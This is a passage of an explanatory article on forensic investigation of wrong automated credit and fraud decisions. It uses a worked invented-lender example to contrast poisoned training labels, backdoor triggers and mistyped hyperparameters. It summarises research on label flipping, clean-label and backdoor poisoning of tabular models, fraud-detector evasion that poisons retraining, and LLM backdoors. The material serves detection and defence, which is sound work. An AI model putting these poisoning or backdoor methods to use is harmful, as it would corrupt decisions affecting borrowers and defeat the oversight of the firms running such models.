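# Finding out why an automated financial decision was wrong: corrupted training data, wrong settings or altered inputs

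## Automated financial decisions and three ways they go wrong

An automated financial decision is an action that a computer system takes, or recommends to staff, based on a statistical model's estimate. For example, a bank refuses a loan because the estimated chance of default is too high, a card issuer blocks a payment because it resembles past fraud, or a fund sells a share because its model forecasts a fall in price. A wrong decision may result from the data the model learned from, the settings people chose for it, or the information it received about the case. Baggili and Behzadan (2019), in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, proposed the name AI forensics for investigations into such errors and placed it within digital forensics, the discipline that recovers evidence from computers in a form that a court can accept.

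Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Wall Street*, list credit scoring, fraud screening and algorithmic trading among the tasks that financial firms now automate. They observe that a model's output often triggers the next step (a blocked transaction, an approved credit line, a rebalanced portfolio) with little chance for a person to intervene. In Britain, 86% of the 196 firms that answered the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reported using AI, up from 75% in 2024, though Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the mix of respondents changed between the two surveys. Firms delegate much less to AI agents, programs that plan and carry out multi-step tasks. Fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments, according to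 Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The decisions discussed here come from predictive models, which are older and simpler than agents.

### From past cases to an action

A firm builds a predictive model from past cases whose outcomes it knows. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (Chi and Birbil, 2026) uses a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. Each record holds ten facts, including age, monthly income, debt ratio and earlier late payments, plus a label that marks whether the borrower fell 90 days or more behind. In fraud screening the label would be "fraud" or "genuine", and in trading it might be the price an hour later. Training finds the parameters, such as the weight on an applicant's debt, that make the model's estimates fit those labels best.

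Other numbers, called hyperparameters, are chosen by people, or by a search procedure that people set up, rather than learned in training. One example is the strength of a penalty on large weights. Choices about preparing the data have a similar effect. Chi and Birbil replaced missing values with the median and trimmed extreme ones, but another analyst could reasonably have made different choices and got a somewhat different model of the same borrowers.

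Once the model is in service, the firm feeds it new cases and gets an estimate for each, a step called inference. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, divides the life of a predictive model into a training stage and a deployment stage. To turn the estimate into an action, the firm needs a cut-off, for example refusing every applicant whose estimated chance of default exceeds 10%. A lender may well use two cut-offs. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Credit Risk Assessment using Machine Learning* (2025) describes a system that uses thresholds to sort applicants into approval, human review and rejection, and lets the lender adjust the rules.

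Investigators can easily overlook the cut-off. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines models as methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates, and excludes fixed rules with no such theory behind them. A bare cut-off is arguably not part of the model under that definition, so a check confined to the model could miss a wrong cut-off.

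### A small invented lender

The figures in this example are invented. A lender has records of 10,000 past loans. It knows only each borrower's level of debt, x, where x = 0 means ordinary and x = 2 means high.

| Debt | Loans | Defaults | Default rate | Odds of default | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (x = 0) | 9,000 | 454 | 5.0% | 0.053 | −2.935 |
| High (x = 2) | 1,000 | 150 | 15.0% | 0.176 | −1.735 |

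The odds of default are the number of defaults divided by the number of repayments, so 150 to 850 for the high-debt group, or 0.176. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that figure. Statisticians use log-odds because they can take any value, unlike a probability, which must stay between 0 and 1. A model can therefore add up the effects of different facts about a person. Log-odds of zero mean that default and repayment are equally likely, and lower log-odds mean a safer loan.

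The lender fits a logistic regression, a model that treats the log-odds as a straight-line function of the inputs. With two groups and two parameters the line can pass through both points:

log-odds of default = −2.935 + 0.6x

Each extra unit of debt adds 0.6 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8. The lender converts log-odds w to a probability with the logistic function, which *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) writes as e^w / (1 + e^w). For a high-debt applicant, w is −1.735 and the probability is 15%. This is above the 10% cut-off, so the lender refuses the loan. An applicant with ordinary debt has a probability of 5% and gets the loan.

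By using a 10% cut-off, the lender in effect treats one avoided default as worth nine good customers turned away. Chi and Birbil assess credit models by their net benefit, which is the number of defaulters the model flags minus p/(1 − p) times the number of good borrowers it flags, where p is the cut-off. At 10%, that factor is one ninth. Refusing the whole high-debt group avoids 150 defaults and loses 850 good customers, who count for about 94, so refusing them gives the higher net benefit. If only 80 of the thousand had defaulted, the comparison would have been 80 against 102, and the lender should have approved the group.

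Real lenders use more inputs than the toy model, and often other methods. *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Neural Networks for Few-Shot Credit Risk Assessment* (2025) notes that logistic regression is common in credit scorecards because staff can interpret it. However, *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025) found that methods which combine many decision trees predicted default better. The toy model's advantage is that a reader can check every number by hand.

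### A faulty decision is not the same as a bad outcome

A faulty decision is an output that differs from what the approved model, trained on sound data, would have given on true inputs. This definition does not depend on whether the borrower repays. If the lender approves an ordinary-debt applicant with an estimated 5% chance of default and she defaults, the lender loses money even though nobody made a mistake. A 5% estimate implies that about one such borrower in twenty will default. In the invented records, 454 of them did, and none of those defaults is by itself evidence of a fault.

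A wrong decision can also turn out well, and this causes more trouble in practice. Suppose the lender wrongly approves a high-debt applicant because it estimates her default risk at 8% when it is really 15%. She still has an 85% chance of repaying, so most faults of this kind cause no loss that would draw attention to them. Even a default is weak evidence of a fault, because it is less than twice as likely at a true risk of 15% as at 8%. Nobody ever observes one person's true risk, a difficulty that *Quantitative Methods in Finance* mentions in its account of a study of Taiwanese credit card clients.

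Comparing predictions with outcomes across many loans can show that a model is inaccurate. If a model gives each of a hundred loans an 8% chance of default, about eight should default. Luck alone would produce fifteen or more defaults in only one or two such batches out of a hundred, so it would be a poor explanation for fifteen. The Federal Reserve recommends this kind of comparison, which it calls outcomes analysis. The comparison cannot show what went wrong with a particular applicant's score.

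In the definition, "output" means both the score and the action. If a lender only answers yes or no, a score of 12% instead of the correct 15% does no harm because the applicant is still refused. But a lender that sets interest rates by risk would charge the wrong rate.

### The same applicant at 8%

Suppose the lender's log records an approval for an applicant whose true debt is high, with an estimated chance of default of about 8%. The cut-off was correctly set at 10%, so the error is in the score. An 8% chance is −2.44 in log-odds, whereas the sound model gives −1.735. The score is therefore 0.7 too low in log-odds, which halves the odds of default. A drop of 0.46 would have been enough to get her approved.

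At least three histories fit:

- Someone changed the labels on past loans, so that high-debt defaults appeared as repayments and the model learned too small a weight for debt.
- The training data were sound, but a penalty on large weights was far too strong and shrank the weight on debt.
- The model was exactly the one that the lender had approved, and the debt figure that reached it was lower than the true one.

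An investigator who sees only the approval and the 8% cannot tell which of the three causes is responsible, and what more she can find out depends on what she can access. Baggili and Behzadan divide the evidence in a similar way, into the dataset and its modification history, the training process and its hyperparameters, and the usage logs of the application around the model.

Each history closely resembles others, some of them innocent, which the investigator must also consider. Training data can go bad without an attacker. A collections department may record defaults months late, so that loans already in trouble still look healthy when the lender trains its model. A default labelled "repaid" pulls the weight down by the same amount whether the label came from data error or sabotage. An article in Mondaq, a legal publication, argued in July 2026 that poor data should be called poisoned only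 if somebody manipulated them deliberately, because the investigation, the legal analysis and the remedy all differ. The article also warns that a firm may mistake the effects of poisoning for ordinary error because it never tested for anything else.

Drift is a change in the world after training that makes an untampered model less accurate. For example, interest rates might rise, and a quarter of high-debt borrowers might now default. Drift alone cannot explain the 8%, because a model with fixed parameters always gives the same input the same score. It would still output 15%, though that figure would be out of date. But many firms retrain continually, as Zeng and colleagues point out, and changes in the world then affect the parameters. If the lender had properly retrained and approved its model on two easy years in which only 8% of high-debt borrowers defaulted, 8% would be the right output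 of a sound model, even if the borrower later defaulted.

Finally, the model may work as designed and still give a poor estimate for a particular person. The invented lender's model has one input, so it gives 15% to every high-debt applicant, including one with savings worth twice her debts. The Federal Reserve describes models as simplified representations with limitations. It adds that even a sound model carries high risk if a bank misapplies it, as the invented lender would if it scored small businesses with a model of personal loans. In either case, a customer may have a good complaint about the lender's choice or use of a model, but searching for tampered records will not resolve it.

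### What happened, and whether anyone meant it

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) divides failures by intent into those that an active adversary causes and those in which a system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". This division helps a security team plan its defences, but an investigator cannot start with it, because intent is usually the last thing she can establish. She can establish earlier that certain labels are wrong, or that the logged debt figure does not match the applicant's bank statements.

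A clean security log does not show that an error was accidental. In the classification by Siva Kumar and colleagues, neither poisoning nor altering a query violates access controls in the traditional sense. The attacker submits data through the same channel as everyone else.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) examined 92 AI incidents in a public database and found some malicious intent in eight. This is a weak guide to finance today because the count is old, it covers AI of every kind, and the database would not include attacks that nobody noticed. Still, it seems enough to make accident the sensible starting guess when there is no particular reason to suspect anyone.

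Wrong credit scores can spread widely by accident, as they did at Equifax, one of the large US credit bureaus. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB (2025), found that on 17 March 2022 the company changed the code on a server that ran its scoring models. The new code calculated facts that depend on the date, such as whether a person had ever been 60 days late on a credit card, from a fixed date instead of the current one. The scoring formulas used these wrong facts until 8 April. By the company's own analysis, over 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, and lenders may have offered thousands of them worse terms. The CFPB did not allege an attack in its order. As happens fairly often, the case could fit more than one of the categories used here. The model received false inputs, though nobody had tampered with the model itself, but a fixed date in live code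 could also count as a wrong setting.

### Why the cause matters

Equifax had to correct its code, and retraining the scoring models would not have helped. Similarly, if the debt figure was false, the invented lender's model is fine, and the lender needs to look at how figures reach it. If the labels were wrong, the lender has to clean the records before retraining, because retraining on the same records would reproduce the fault. If the penalty was wrong, the records can stay as they are. Fixing the cause may also take less time than repairing its effects. In a separate coding error in March 2022, Equifax duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 consumer files. It fixed that code on 12 April, but the CFPB found that removing the duplicates took until at least November.

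The cause also determines which other decisions are suspect. A false debt figure casts doubt on one application, and perhaps on others that came through the same broker. Corrupted labels or a wrong penalty cast doubt on every decision by that version of the model, especially those about high-debt applicants, and on any other model that shares the data or the configuration. At Equifax, the dates of the code change identified the period to examine but not the full extent of the damage, because the company had also sold some of the incorrect data to others, who may have used it to compute their own wrong scores.

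A lender is generally answerable to the customer and the regulator for a wrong decision, whatever caused it. The CFPB ordered Equifax to pay $15 million for the coding errors and several other failings, even though there was no attacker. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports a similar position from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, that firms cannot pass responsibility to algorithms or technology vendors. The cause may still decide whether the lender can recover the money from someone else, since a data supplier that delivered corrupted records is in a different position from an applicant who lied about her debts or an employee who mistyped a setting. This question will come up often, because third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms described in the Bank of England's survey, and 53% of those with the highest stakes, according to Lewis Silkin.

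## How corrupted training data produces a wrong decision

A lender that trains correctly on false records gets a wrong model, because training fits the parameters to whatever the file contains. In one of the three histories behind the 8% score, someone had changed the labels on past loans. Changing 70 labels in the invented lender's file is enough to produce that score. Careless record-keeping could have the same effect, but an attacker can choose which records to change, and that choice matters more than the number of changes.

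### The attacker's problem and the lender's problem

In data poisoning the attacker changes records and leaves the parameters alone. The lender then trains as usual and arrives at the wrong parameters itself. Researchers therefore write poisoning as a problem with two levels, in which the lender's training sits inside the attacker's choice:

Attacker: choose D′ from C so that g(θ*) is as low as possible.

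Lender: θ* = the θ that minimises the sum of ℓ(f(x; θ), y) over all records in D′.

- D′ is the changed training file. C is the set of files that the attacker is able to produce, for example every file that differs from the genuine one in at most 70 labels.
- x holds the facts about a borrower, and y is the label, 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan.
- θ stands for the parameters, which are −2.935 and 0.6 in the sound model, and f(x; θ) is the chance of default that they give.
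- ℓ is the loss on one record. It equals −ln f for a default and −ln(1 − f) for a repaid loan, so a confident wrong estimate costs the most.
- θ* is the set of parameters that the lender ends up with, and g measures what the attacker cares about, in this case the score of a high-debt applicant.

The lender's half is easy to solve for the invented model. If a group has n loans and k recorded defaults, and the model gives everyone in it the probability p, the group's total loss is −k ln p − (n − k) ln(1 − p). This is smallest at p = k/n, the group's recorded default rate. The line can pass through both groups' points, so training returns this rate for each group, and the attacker can calculate it with simple arithmetic.

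This shortcut does not work for a real model with dozens of inputs. In principle, the attacker would have to retrain the model on every candidate file, and there are far too many ways to pick 70 records out of 10,000 to try them all. Attackers instead use approximations or trial and error.

### Seventy changed labels

Suppose someone relabels 70 of the 150 high-debt defaults as repaid. The file now shows 80 defaults and 920 repayments in that group, which gives odds of 0.087 and log-odds of −2.442. The ordinary-debt group has not changed, so the new weight on debt is

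(−2.442 + 2.935) / 2 = 0.25

and the model becomes log-odds = −2.935 + 0.25x. A high-debt applicant scores 8% and gets the loan. The attacker even had some room to spare, since 51 changed labels would have brought the score down to 9.9%.

The 70 labels are 0.7% of the file but 47% of the high-debt defaults. If the attacker had picked 70 labels at random, most would have belonged to repaid loans with ordinary debt. The high-debt score would have risen slightly, to about 15.5%, and no decision would have changed. Clerical errors scattered evenly over the file also do little harm here, but late recording of defaults on one type of loan could do as much damage as the attacker.

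A lender that checked only overall accuracy would not notice the poisoning. Suppose it tests both models on the 10,000 loans with their true labels, and counts a decision as correct if the model refused a defaulter or approved someone who repaid. The sound model gets 8,696 loans right (87%). The poisoned model approves everybody and gets 9,396 right (94%). The poisoned model scores higher because accuracy gives a missed default the same weight as a good customer turned away, while the lender's 10% cut-off implies that a missed default is nine times worse.

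Credit analysts often prefer AUC, the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer (ties count as half). Both models rate high debt as riskier than ordinary debt, so both have an AUC of 0.58. The average loss per record worsens only from 0.222 to 0.225.

The lender would probably test the model on a held-back part of the same file, which has the same false labels, so the predicted and recorded default rates would both be 8%. To find the fault, it would have to compare predicted and actual defaults for the high-debt group alone, using loans whose outcomes came from a different source. After 200 new high-debt approvals, the lender would expect 16 defaults and see about 30. However, it could make this comparison only after it had lent the money and the loans had had time to default.

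### Other changes to the file

Changing labels is the most direct method, but the attacker could reach the same 8% in other ways.

| Change to the invented file | Records | High-debt score | Ordinary-debt score | Weight on debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15.0% | 5.0% | 0.60 |
| Relabel high-debt defaults as repaid | 70 | 8.0% | 5.0% | 0.25 |
| Delete high-debt defaults | 76 | 8.0% | 5.0% | 0.25 |
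| Record high-debt defaulters as having ordinary debt | 76 | 8.0% | 5.8% | 0.17 |
| Add repaid high-debt loans | 875 | 8.0% | 5.0% | 0.25 |
| Relabel loans at random | 70 | 15.5% | 5.7% | 0.56 |

Zeng and colleagues give financial examples of several of these. For labels, they cite attacks that flip the targets of price-prediction models for profit, and random label corruption in fraud detection. For features, the recorded facts other than the outcome, they cite work on forecasting models and on grouping transactions. In the invented file, a feature change can be distinguished from the others because it moves defaulters into the ordinary-debt group, which raises that group's score as well.

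Injecting records is less efficient. An attacker would have to add 875 repaid loans to dilute 150 defaults to 8%, and somebody might notice that the high-debt group had nearly doubled. The injection attacks Zeng and colleagues mention include adding disguised samples to the training data of compliance models, and manipulating models that retrain a little at a time so that the boundary between approval and refusal moves gradually.

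The 875 loans could also be real. In clean-label poisoning, every label is correct, and the harm comes from which cases the attacker adds. An auditor who checked each loan against bank statements would find nothing false. Deleting records can also corrupt the data while leaving every remaining record true. This can happen innocently, as when a data supplier leaves out accounts that the original lender had already sold to debt collectors.

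Relabelling, deletion and injection produce almost identical parameters in the table. An investigator with only the poisoned model could not tell which one had been used, and would need the training file and some record of how it had changed.

### General damage and chosen cases

Some poisoning makes a model worse for everybody, and routine monitoring tends to detect it. Random relabelling is a weak example. Other attacks are designed to change particular decisions without affecting the rest, so monitoring may miss them entirely. This kind of attack suits someone who wants a particular loan approved.

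The 70 changed labels fall in between. The attacker may have wanted only one loan approved, but the poisoned model approves every high-debt applicant. This is hard to avoid with logistic regression, because the model applies a single weight to the whole group and one changed label moves the high-debt score by only a tenth of a percentage point. Decision-tree models can behave very differently.

*Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) tested the extreme case, an attack on a single prediction, using 30 public datasets in which each row has one of two labels. For each target row, the attacker replaced one randomly chosen training row with an exact copy of the target that had the wrong label. The models then trained on at most 2,400 rows.

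With a random forest, which trains many decision trees on random samples of the data and combines their votes, one copy with a false label reversed 98.7% of the predictions that had been correct. The figure was 52% for CatBoost, which builds trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of those before it, and 1.8% for logistic regression. A copy with the true label reversed none of the three models' predictions, so the false label caused the reversals.

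The way trees are trained probably explains the figure for random forests. Each tree usually trains on rows drawn with replacement, and a given row appears in about 63% of such samples. If the trees grow until they separate every case, as they do by default in common software, every tree that received the false copy will give its label to the identical target, and those trees are already a majority.

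The study mainly tested tabular foundation models, a newer kind of model that has learned in advance from a large number of artificial tables. To make a prediction, such a model reads a set of labelled rows alongside the new case, with no training run on the firm's data. One false copy reversed 53% of correct predictions in one such model, TabICL, and 65% in another, TabPFN, and three copies reversed almost all. Across the datasets, AUC on the other test rows changed by at most 0.001 on average. Alparslan points out that an attacker could delete the false row after the prediction. With an ordinary model, the record must be in the file during training.

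These results probably overstate the danger to a bank. The attacker needs write access to the data and must know the target's exact values in advance, though an applicant knows what she will submit. An exact copy is also easy to find if anyone searches for duplicates. Alparslan used exact copies because no other row can be closer to the target, so they should show a model's reliance on similar rows most clearly. A genuine record identical to the target, with the true label, was enough to defeat a single false copy.

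### Backdoors

In a backdoor attack, the model learns from poisoned data to respond to a trigger, and anyone who uses the trigger benefits. The attacker therefore does not have to know in advance who will apply.

The invented model can learn a backdoor if it has a second input. Let z be 1 when an application carries a certain new broker code, and 0 otherwise:

log-odds of default = −2.935 + 0.6x + vz

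None of the 10,000 genuine loans carries the code. The attacker adds 20 fabricated high-debt loans that do, all marked as repaid. Only those 20 records affect v, and all of them pull it down, because a lower v means a smaller training loss on a repaid loan. v would fall without limit if there were no penalty on large weights, but with a mild penalty (half the square of v, added to the total training loss) it settles at about −1.1. A high-debt applicant with the code now scores 5.5% and gets the loan, while one without the code still scores about 15%. Tests on applications without the code would give practically the same results as before.

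The attacker might not need to fabricate anything. Suppose 20 real borrowers with ordinary debt apply with the code and repay their loans. Every record is true, but v still comes out at about −0.6, and a later high-debt applicant who uses the code scores 9.0%, just under the cut-off. Zeng and colleagues list clean-label triggers as a threat to credit approval and fraud screening in federated learning, where several firms train a shared model without pooling their records.

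A broker code that no genuine loan carries would be easy to spot. A less obvious trigger is hard to design for tabular data because many columns hold categories, such as occupation, where an impossible value stands out. In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) worked around this by converting each category to a number based on its rarity, from 0 for the most common value to near 1 for rare ones. This let them treat all columns alike.

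Their attacker first trains a model on the converted file. From the records without the desired label, the attacker picks those the model rates closest to it and uses them to compute a single set of shifts across the columns that pushes records towards that label. The attacker then applies the shifts to a fraction of the file, keeping every value within the range found in the data, gives these records the desired label and converts the numbers back to categories. Once the victim has trained a model on the altered file, the same shifts act as the trigger when applied to a new case. Because the shifts are added to each case's own values, triggered records need not look alike.

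Tajalli and colleagues tested the attack on five datasets and four types of model, including XGBoost, a tree-based method in wide commercial use. In most settings, the model gave nearly all triggered inputs the label the attacker wanted. The attack also worked on Google's commercial service for automated model training. Two of the four published defences they tried detected none of the attacks, and the other two failed in more than three-quarters of cases. However, they assumed an attacker who has full access to the training data and can change labels. At a bank, that would be an insider or a firm that prepares the data.

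The largest experiments on how many poisoned records a backdoor needs come from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise, although those documents were only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. With 100 documents the attack failed. They did not test whether such backdoors survive the later training that makes a model safe to release, and in a related experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They also did not study loan models, which are far smaller and learn from fixed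 columns, so the figure of 250 does not apply to lenders. But the number of records the invented backdoor needs also does not depend on the size of the file. With the same penalty, 20 records with the code would have the same effect among ten million genuine loans as among ten thousand, because no genuine loan contradicts them. The label attack, by contrast, would require changing 700 labels in a file ten times as large.

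### How an undetected fraud becomes a training record

A criminal outside the bank usually cannot edit its training data or choose the labels. The bank labels a transfer as fraud if its detector flags it and staff confirm the fraud, and as legitimate if the detector lets it through. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) shows how an attacker can exploit this. A fraudulent transfer that gets past the detector is an evasion, meaning it deceives the model at inference. The bank then labels the transfer legitimate and uses that false label when it next retrains the detector, so the attacker has also poisoned the training data without direct access to it.

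Paladini and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano used two datasets of real, anonymised transfers from one Italian bank. The first covers 583,920 transfers by 53,823 customers in 2012 and 2013, and the second covers 470,950 transfers by 58,504 customers in 2014 and 2015. Both contained only legitimate transfers, so the researchers added fraudulent ones, almost all synthetic, until frauds made up about 1% of each dataset. They trained six fraud detectors on the later data and gave the earlier data to the attacker.

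The simulated attacker has infected the devices of 30 customers with malware, can read their past transfers and can send money from their accounts. The attacker controls how many transfers to make, when and for how much. Most of the detector's inputs are totals and averages that the bank computes from the customer's history, such as the number of payments to the same account within a day, and the attacker can influence these only indirectly. The experiment compared three levels of knowledge:

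- With black-box knowledge, the attacker has only the victims' past transfers.
- With grey-box knowledge, the attacker also knows which inputs the detector uses and how often the bank retrains it.
- With white-box knowledge, the attacker knows everything, including the algorithm, its parameters and the training data.

The attacker studies a victim's habits, drafts a transfer that fits them and tests it on a home-made copy of the bank's detector. If the copy rejects the transfer, the attacker lowers the amount and tries again. If the copy accepts it, the attacker sends it to the bank. If the bank's detector flags the transfer, the bank protects that customer and the attacker loses the account. Otherwise the attacker waits for the bank to retrain its detector, which happens every week or every two weeks, and then repeats the process with more and larger transfers. Paladini and colleagues ran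 a two-month simulation with cautious, medium and greedy strategies, which differed in how fast the amounts grew.

The table gives the money stolen from the 30 victims, in thousands of euros, averaged over the three strategies, with retraining every two weeks. "Defended" refers to a countermeasure the same researchers designed.

| Detector | Black-box | Black-box, defended | White-box | White-box, defended |
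|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 256 | 63 | 673 | 295 |
| Support vector machine | 291 | 25 | 920 | 247 |
| Neural network | 267 | 114 | 502 | 326 |
| Random forest | 55 | 4 | 294 | 89 |
| XGBoost | 187 | 1 | 424 | 102 |
| Active learning (random forest plus neural network) | 53 | 49 | 274 | 207 |

In the worst result, a greedy attacker with full knowledge stole €1,029,231 from a bank that used a support vector machine (a method that separates two classes with a boundary). Attackers with grey-box knowledge had no consistent advantage over those with black-box knowledge. In those two more realistic settings, the bank eventually protected 53% to 91% of the victims, but often too late. The attacker's successful transfers made up only one to two of every 10,000 transfers in the bank's data, and up to about four with full knowledge.

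Random forests did well in Paladini and colleagues' study and very badly in Alparslan's. The two studies used different attacks and different tree settings. Paladini and colleagues limited each tree to five successive splits, so each final group held many transfers and one false label had little effect. Alparslan used default settings. Tree depth may therefore affect how easily someone can poison the model, which makes it hard to call any type of model safe or unsafe in general.

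It is less clear how much of the stolen money resulted from poisoning. The amount stolen typically grew by 20% to 130% a week, but the strategies were designed to raise the amounts. Paladini and colleagues did not run the same attack against a detector that never retrained, so their totals do not separate the effect of poisoning from that of evasion alone. Retraining weekly instead of every two weeks made little difference in most settings. Fraud can also become harder to detect without retraining, because an accepted fraudulent payment enters the customer's history and makes the next payment to the same account look less unusual to the model.

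The simulation also assumes that only the detector catches fraud. Real customers notice missing money and complain, and a bank that then relabels the transfers as fraud removes the poison by the next retraining. This would shorten many attacks, particularly the greedy ones. Small thefts from inattentive customers would be more likely to stay in the data, labelled as legitimate transfers.

To counter the attack, the bank imitates the attacker by creating artificial frauds before each retraining. It takes random legitimate transfers, keeps the amount and the time, and changes details such as the recipient's account and the internet address. It then runs these artificial frauds through the current detector and adds the ones that pass to the training data, correctly labelled "fraud". This nearly stopped the losses for XGBoost when the attacker had limited knowledge. It helped the active learning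 system least, cutting the average theft by 6% under black-box knowledge and 56% under grey-box knowledge. In one black-box setting, the theft rose by 32%. The bank still never detected an attacker with full knowledge, but that attacker stole between 18% and 84% less, and in one test against XGBoost could not get past the detector.

False alarms rose by between 13% and 83%, depending on the detector, and for XGBoost about four in five alerts had been false even before the change. The defence also relies on the bank starting with clean data, and it works mainly by blocking the attacker's first attempts. Once one fraud against a customer had gone undetected, the detector was much less likely to catch later ones. Methods that search for outliers did not consistently help, because the attacker had designed the transfers to look normal.

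The more recent experiments with tabular data do not establish how dangerous this kind of corruption is, because Alparslan and Tajalli's team both let the attacker control the labels, which an outside fraudster cannot do.

### Which routes exist in real firms

Accidental corruption of financial records is well documented. For example, some Equifax files listed debts twice, and any model a lender trained on those files would have learned from the duplicates.

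The first half of the route that Paladini and colleagues describe is everyday crime. They list phishing and banking malware among the common means of internet banking fraud, and no detector catches every case. A bank that treats transfers as legitimate when they are neither flagged nor reported therefore has some mislabelled frauds in its training data, even if nobody planned it. They simulated the second half, in which a criminal deliberately exploits the retraining and raises the amounts step by step.

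To change labels, insert copies or plant triggers, an attacker must be able to write to the data. The plausible candidates are an employee, a data supplier or someone who has broken into the database. Alparslan adds that some data platforms now run tabular foundation models directly on live business tables, where many more people may have write access. Alparslan assumes the attacker has access, as do Tajalli and colleagues, so their success rates measure how often attacks work once an attacker has access, not how often attackers gain it. Public reports would also be a poor guide to how often this happens, since a firm could suffer such an attack without recognising it and would have little reason to announce one it did recognise.

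## How a wrong setting produces a wrong decision

If an analyst trains a model on true records but with the wrong settings, it can also give the high-debt applicant about 8%. These settings, called hyperparameters, control how closely the model may follow the training records, how long training lasts and how much each kind of error counts. A wrong value rarely stops the training, and the model still produces plausible probabilities. Baggili and Behzadan warn that a poor choice of penalty can also make a model fail when conditions change.

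### A penalty entered upside down

Analysts penalise large weights so that a model does not read too much into chance patterns. Training then minimises

total loss + (λ / 2) × β²

where β is the weight on debt and λ is the strength of the penalty. The intercept, −2.935 in the sound model, carries no penalty. The invented lender has 10,000 records and only one weight to learn, so it needs hardly any penalty, and its approved value is λ = 0.001. This leaves β at 0.6.

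Some software, including the widely used library scikit-learn, asks for the inverse strength C = 1/λ. The analyst should enter 1,000. She enters 0.001, the number in the approved specification, and so trains with a penalty of 1,000. Two conditions fix the result, where p₀ and p₂ are the scores for ordinary and high debt:

- 9,000 p₀ + 1,000 p₂ = 604. The intercept is free to move, so the predicted defaults must add up to the recorded ones.
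- 2 × (150 − 1,000 p₂) = 1,000 β. The left side is the pull of the data towards a larger weight, and the right side is the pull of the penalty towards zero.

The solution is a weight of about 0.15 and an intercept of about −2.78. A high-debt applicant scores 7.7% and gets the loan.

The 70 poisoned labels gave 8.0%, so the two faults look alike to the applicant. The ordinary-debt score differs a little more, because the mistyped penalty raises it from 5.0% to 5.9% and the false labels don't change it. But the attack that recorded 76 high-debt defaulters as having ordinary debt produced a high-debt score of 8.0%, an ordinary-debt score of 5.8% and a weight of 0.17. An investigator with only the parameters would struggle to tell that attack from the mistyped penalty.

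The training file gives her more evidence because it still shows 150 defaults among the 1,000 high-debt loans. That is 15%, which contradicts the model's 7.7%, whereas the poisoned file matched the poisoned model. If the lender had held back 2,000 loans for testing, about 200 would have had high debt. The model would predict about 15 defaults among them, but the records would show about 30. She can make this comparison without using an outside source or waiting for new loans to fail, unlike the comparison that exposes false labels.

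However, the lender has to make the comparison by group, because the overall measures give little sign of a problem. The total number of predicted defaults is exactly right, AUC stays at 0.58, and accuracy rises from 87% to 94%, as it did with the poisoned model. The average loss per record worsens from 0.222 to 0.226, but with 2,000 test loans, chance alone could easily move that difference by 0.002 in either direction, so an analyst might reasonably ignore it.

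Most errors in this penalty would not change any decision. With λ = 100, which is 100,000 times the correct value, the high-debt score is still 12.6%. The approvals begin at a penalty of about 319.

She could also make the penalty too strong without confusing C and λ. Some programs add the penalty to the average loss instead of the total, and with 10,000 records a penalty of 0.1 then works like 1,000. Or a colleague might rescale debt so that "high" is 0.2 instead of 2. The weight then has to be 6 instead of 0.6 to give the same scores. This makes the squared weight a hundred times larger, so a penalty of 10 does as much damage as 1,000 did before. A review of the settings alone would find nothing unusual, because nobody changed the penalty.

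### Stopping too soon

Many training programs find the best parameters in small steps. At each step, the program calculates how the average loss would change with each parameter, then moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the move.

Suppose the lender's program starts with a weight of zero and gives everybody the overall default rate of 6.04%. With a learning rate of 1, the first step raises the weight on debt to 0.018. After 10 steps the weight is 0.16 and a high-debt applicant scores 8.1%. That score passes the 10% cut-off at step 21 and reaches 15.0% by about step 200. If the analyst allows only 10 steps, she therefore gets nearly the same model as with the wrong penalty. A wrong learning rate can have the same effect. After 100 steps, the applicant's score is above 14% with a learning rate of 1 but about 8% with a rate of 0.1.

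The direction of the error depends on where training starts. If both parameters start at zero, the model initially gives every applicant a 50% chance of default. That is far too high for either group, so the first steps lower both parameters. After 10 steps at a learning rate of 1, the model gives applicants with ordinary debt a 13.1% chance of default and those with high debt a 10.3% chance. It would therefore rate high debt as safer than ordinary debt, and the lender would refuse everyone, which staff would presumably notice within a day.

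A learning rate that is far too high also tends to be obvious. In the invented model, when the rate is above about 25, the steps overshoot and the parameters swing back and forth without settling.

Analysts sometimes stop training early on purpose, because this restrains the weights much as a penalty does. They normally stop when the loss on held-back loans no longer improves. If the loss was recorded during training, a run that ended too soon would show it still falling at the last step. Some programs stop at a fixed limit, return the parameters they have reached and issue a warning. In an automatic overnight retraining, that warning may go to a log that nobody reads.

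### Trees that split too little or too much

A decision tree divides borrowers by one fact after another and scores each borrower by the recorded default rate of their final group. Its depth is the number of successive splits. If the lender used a tree with a depth of zero, everyone would score 6.0% and get a loan.

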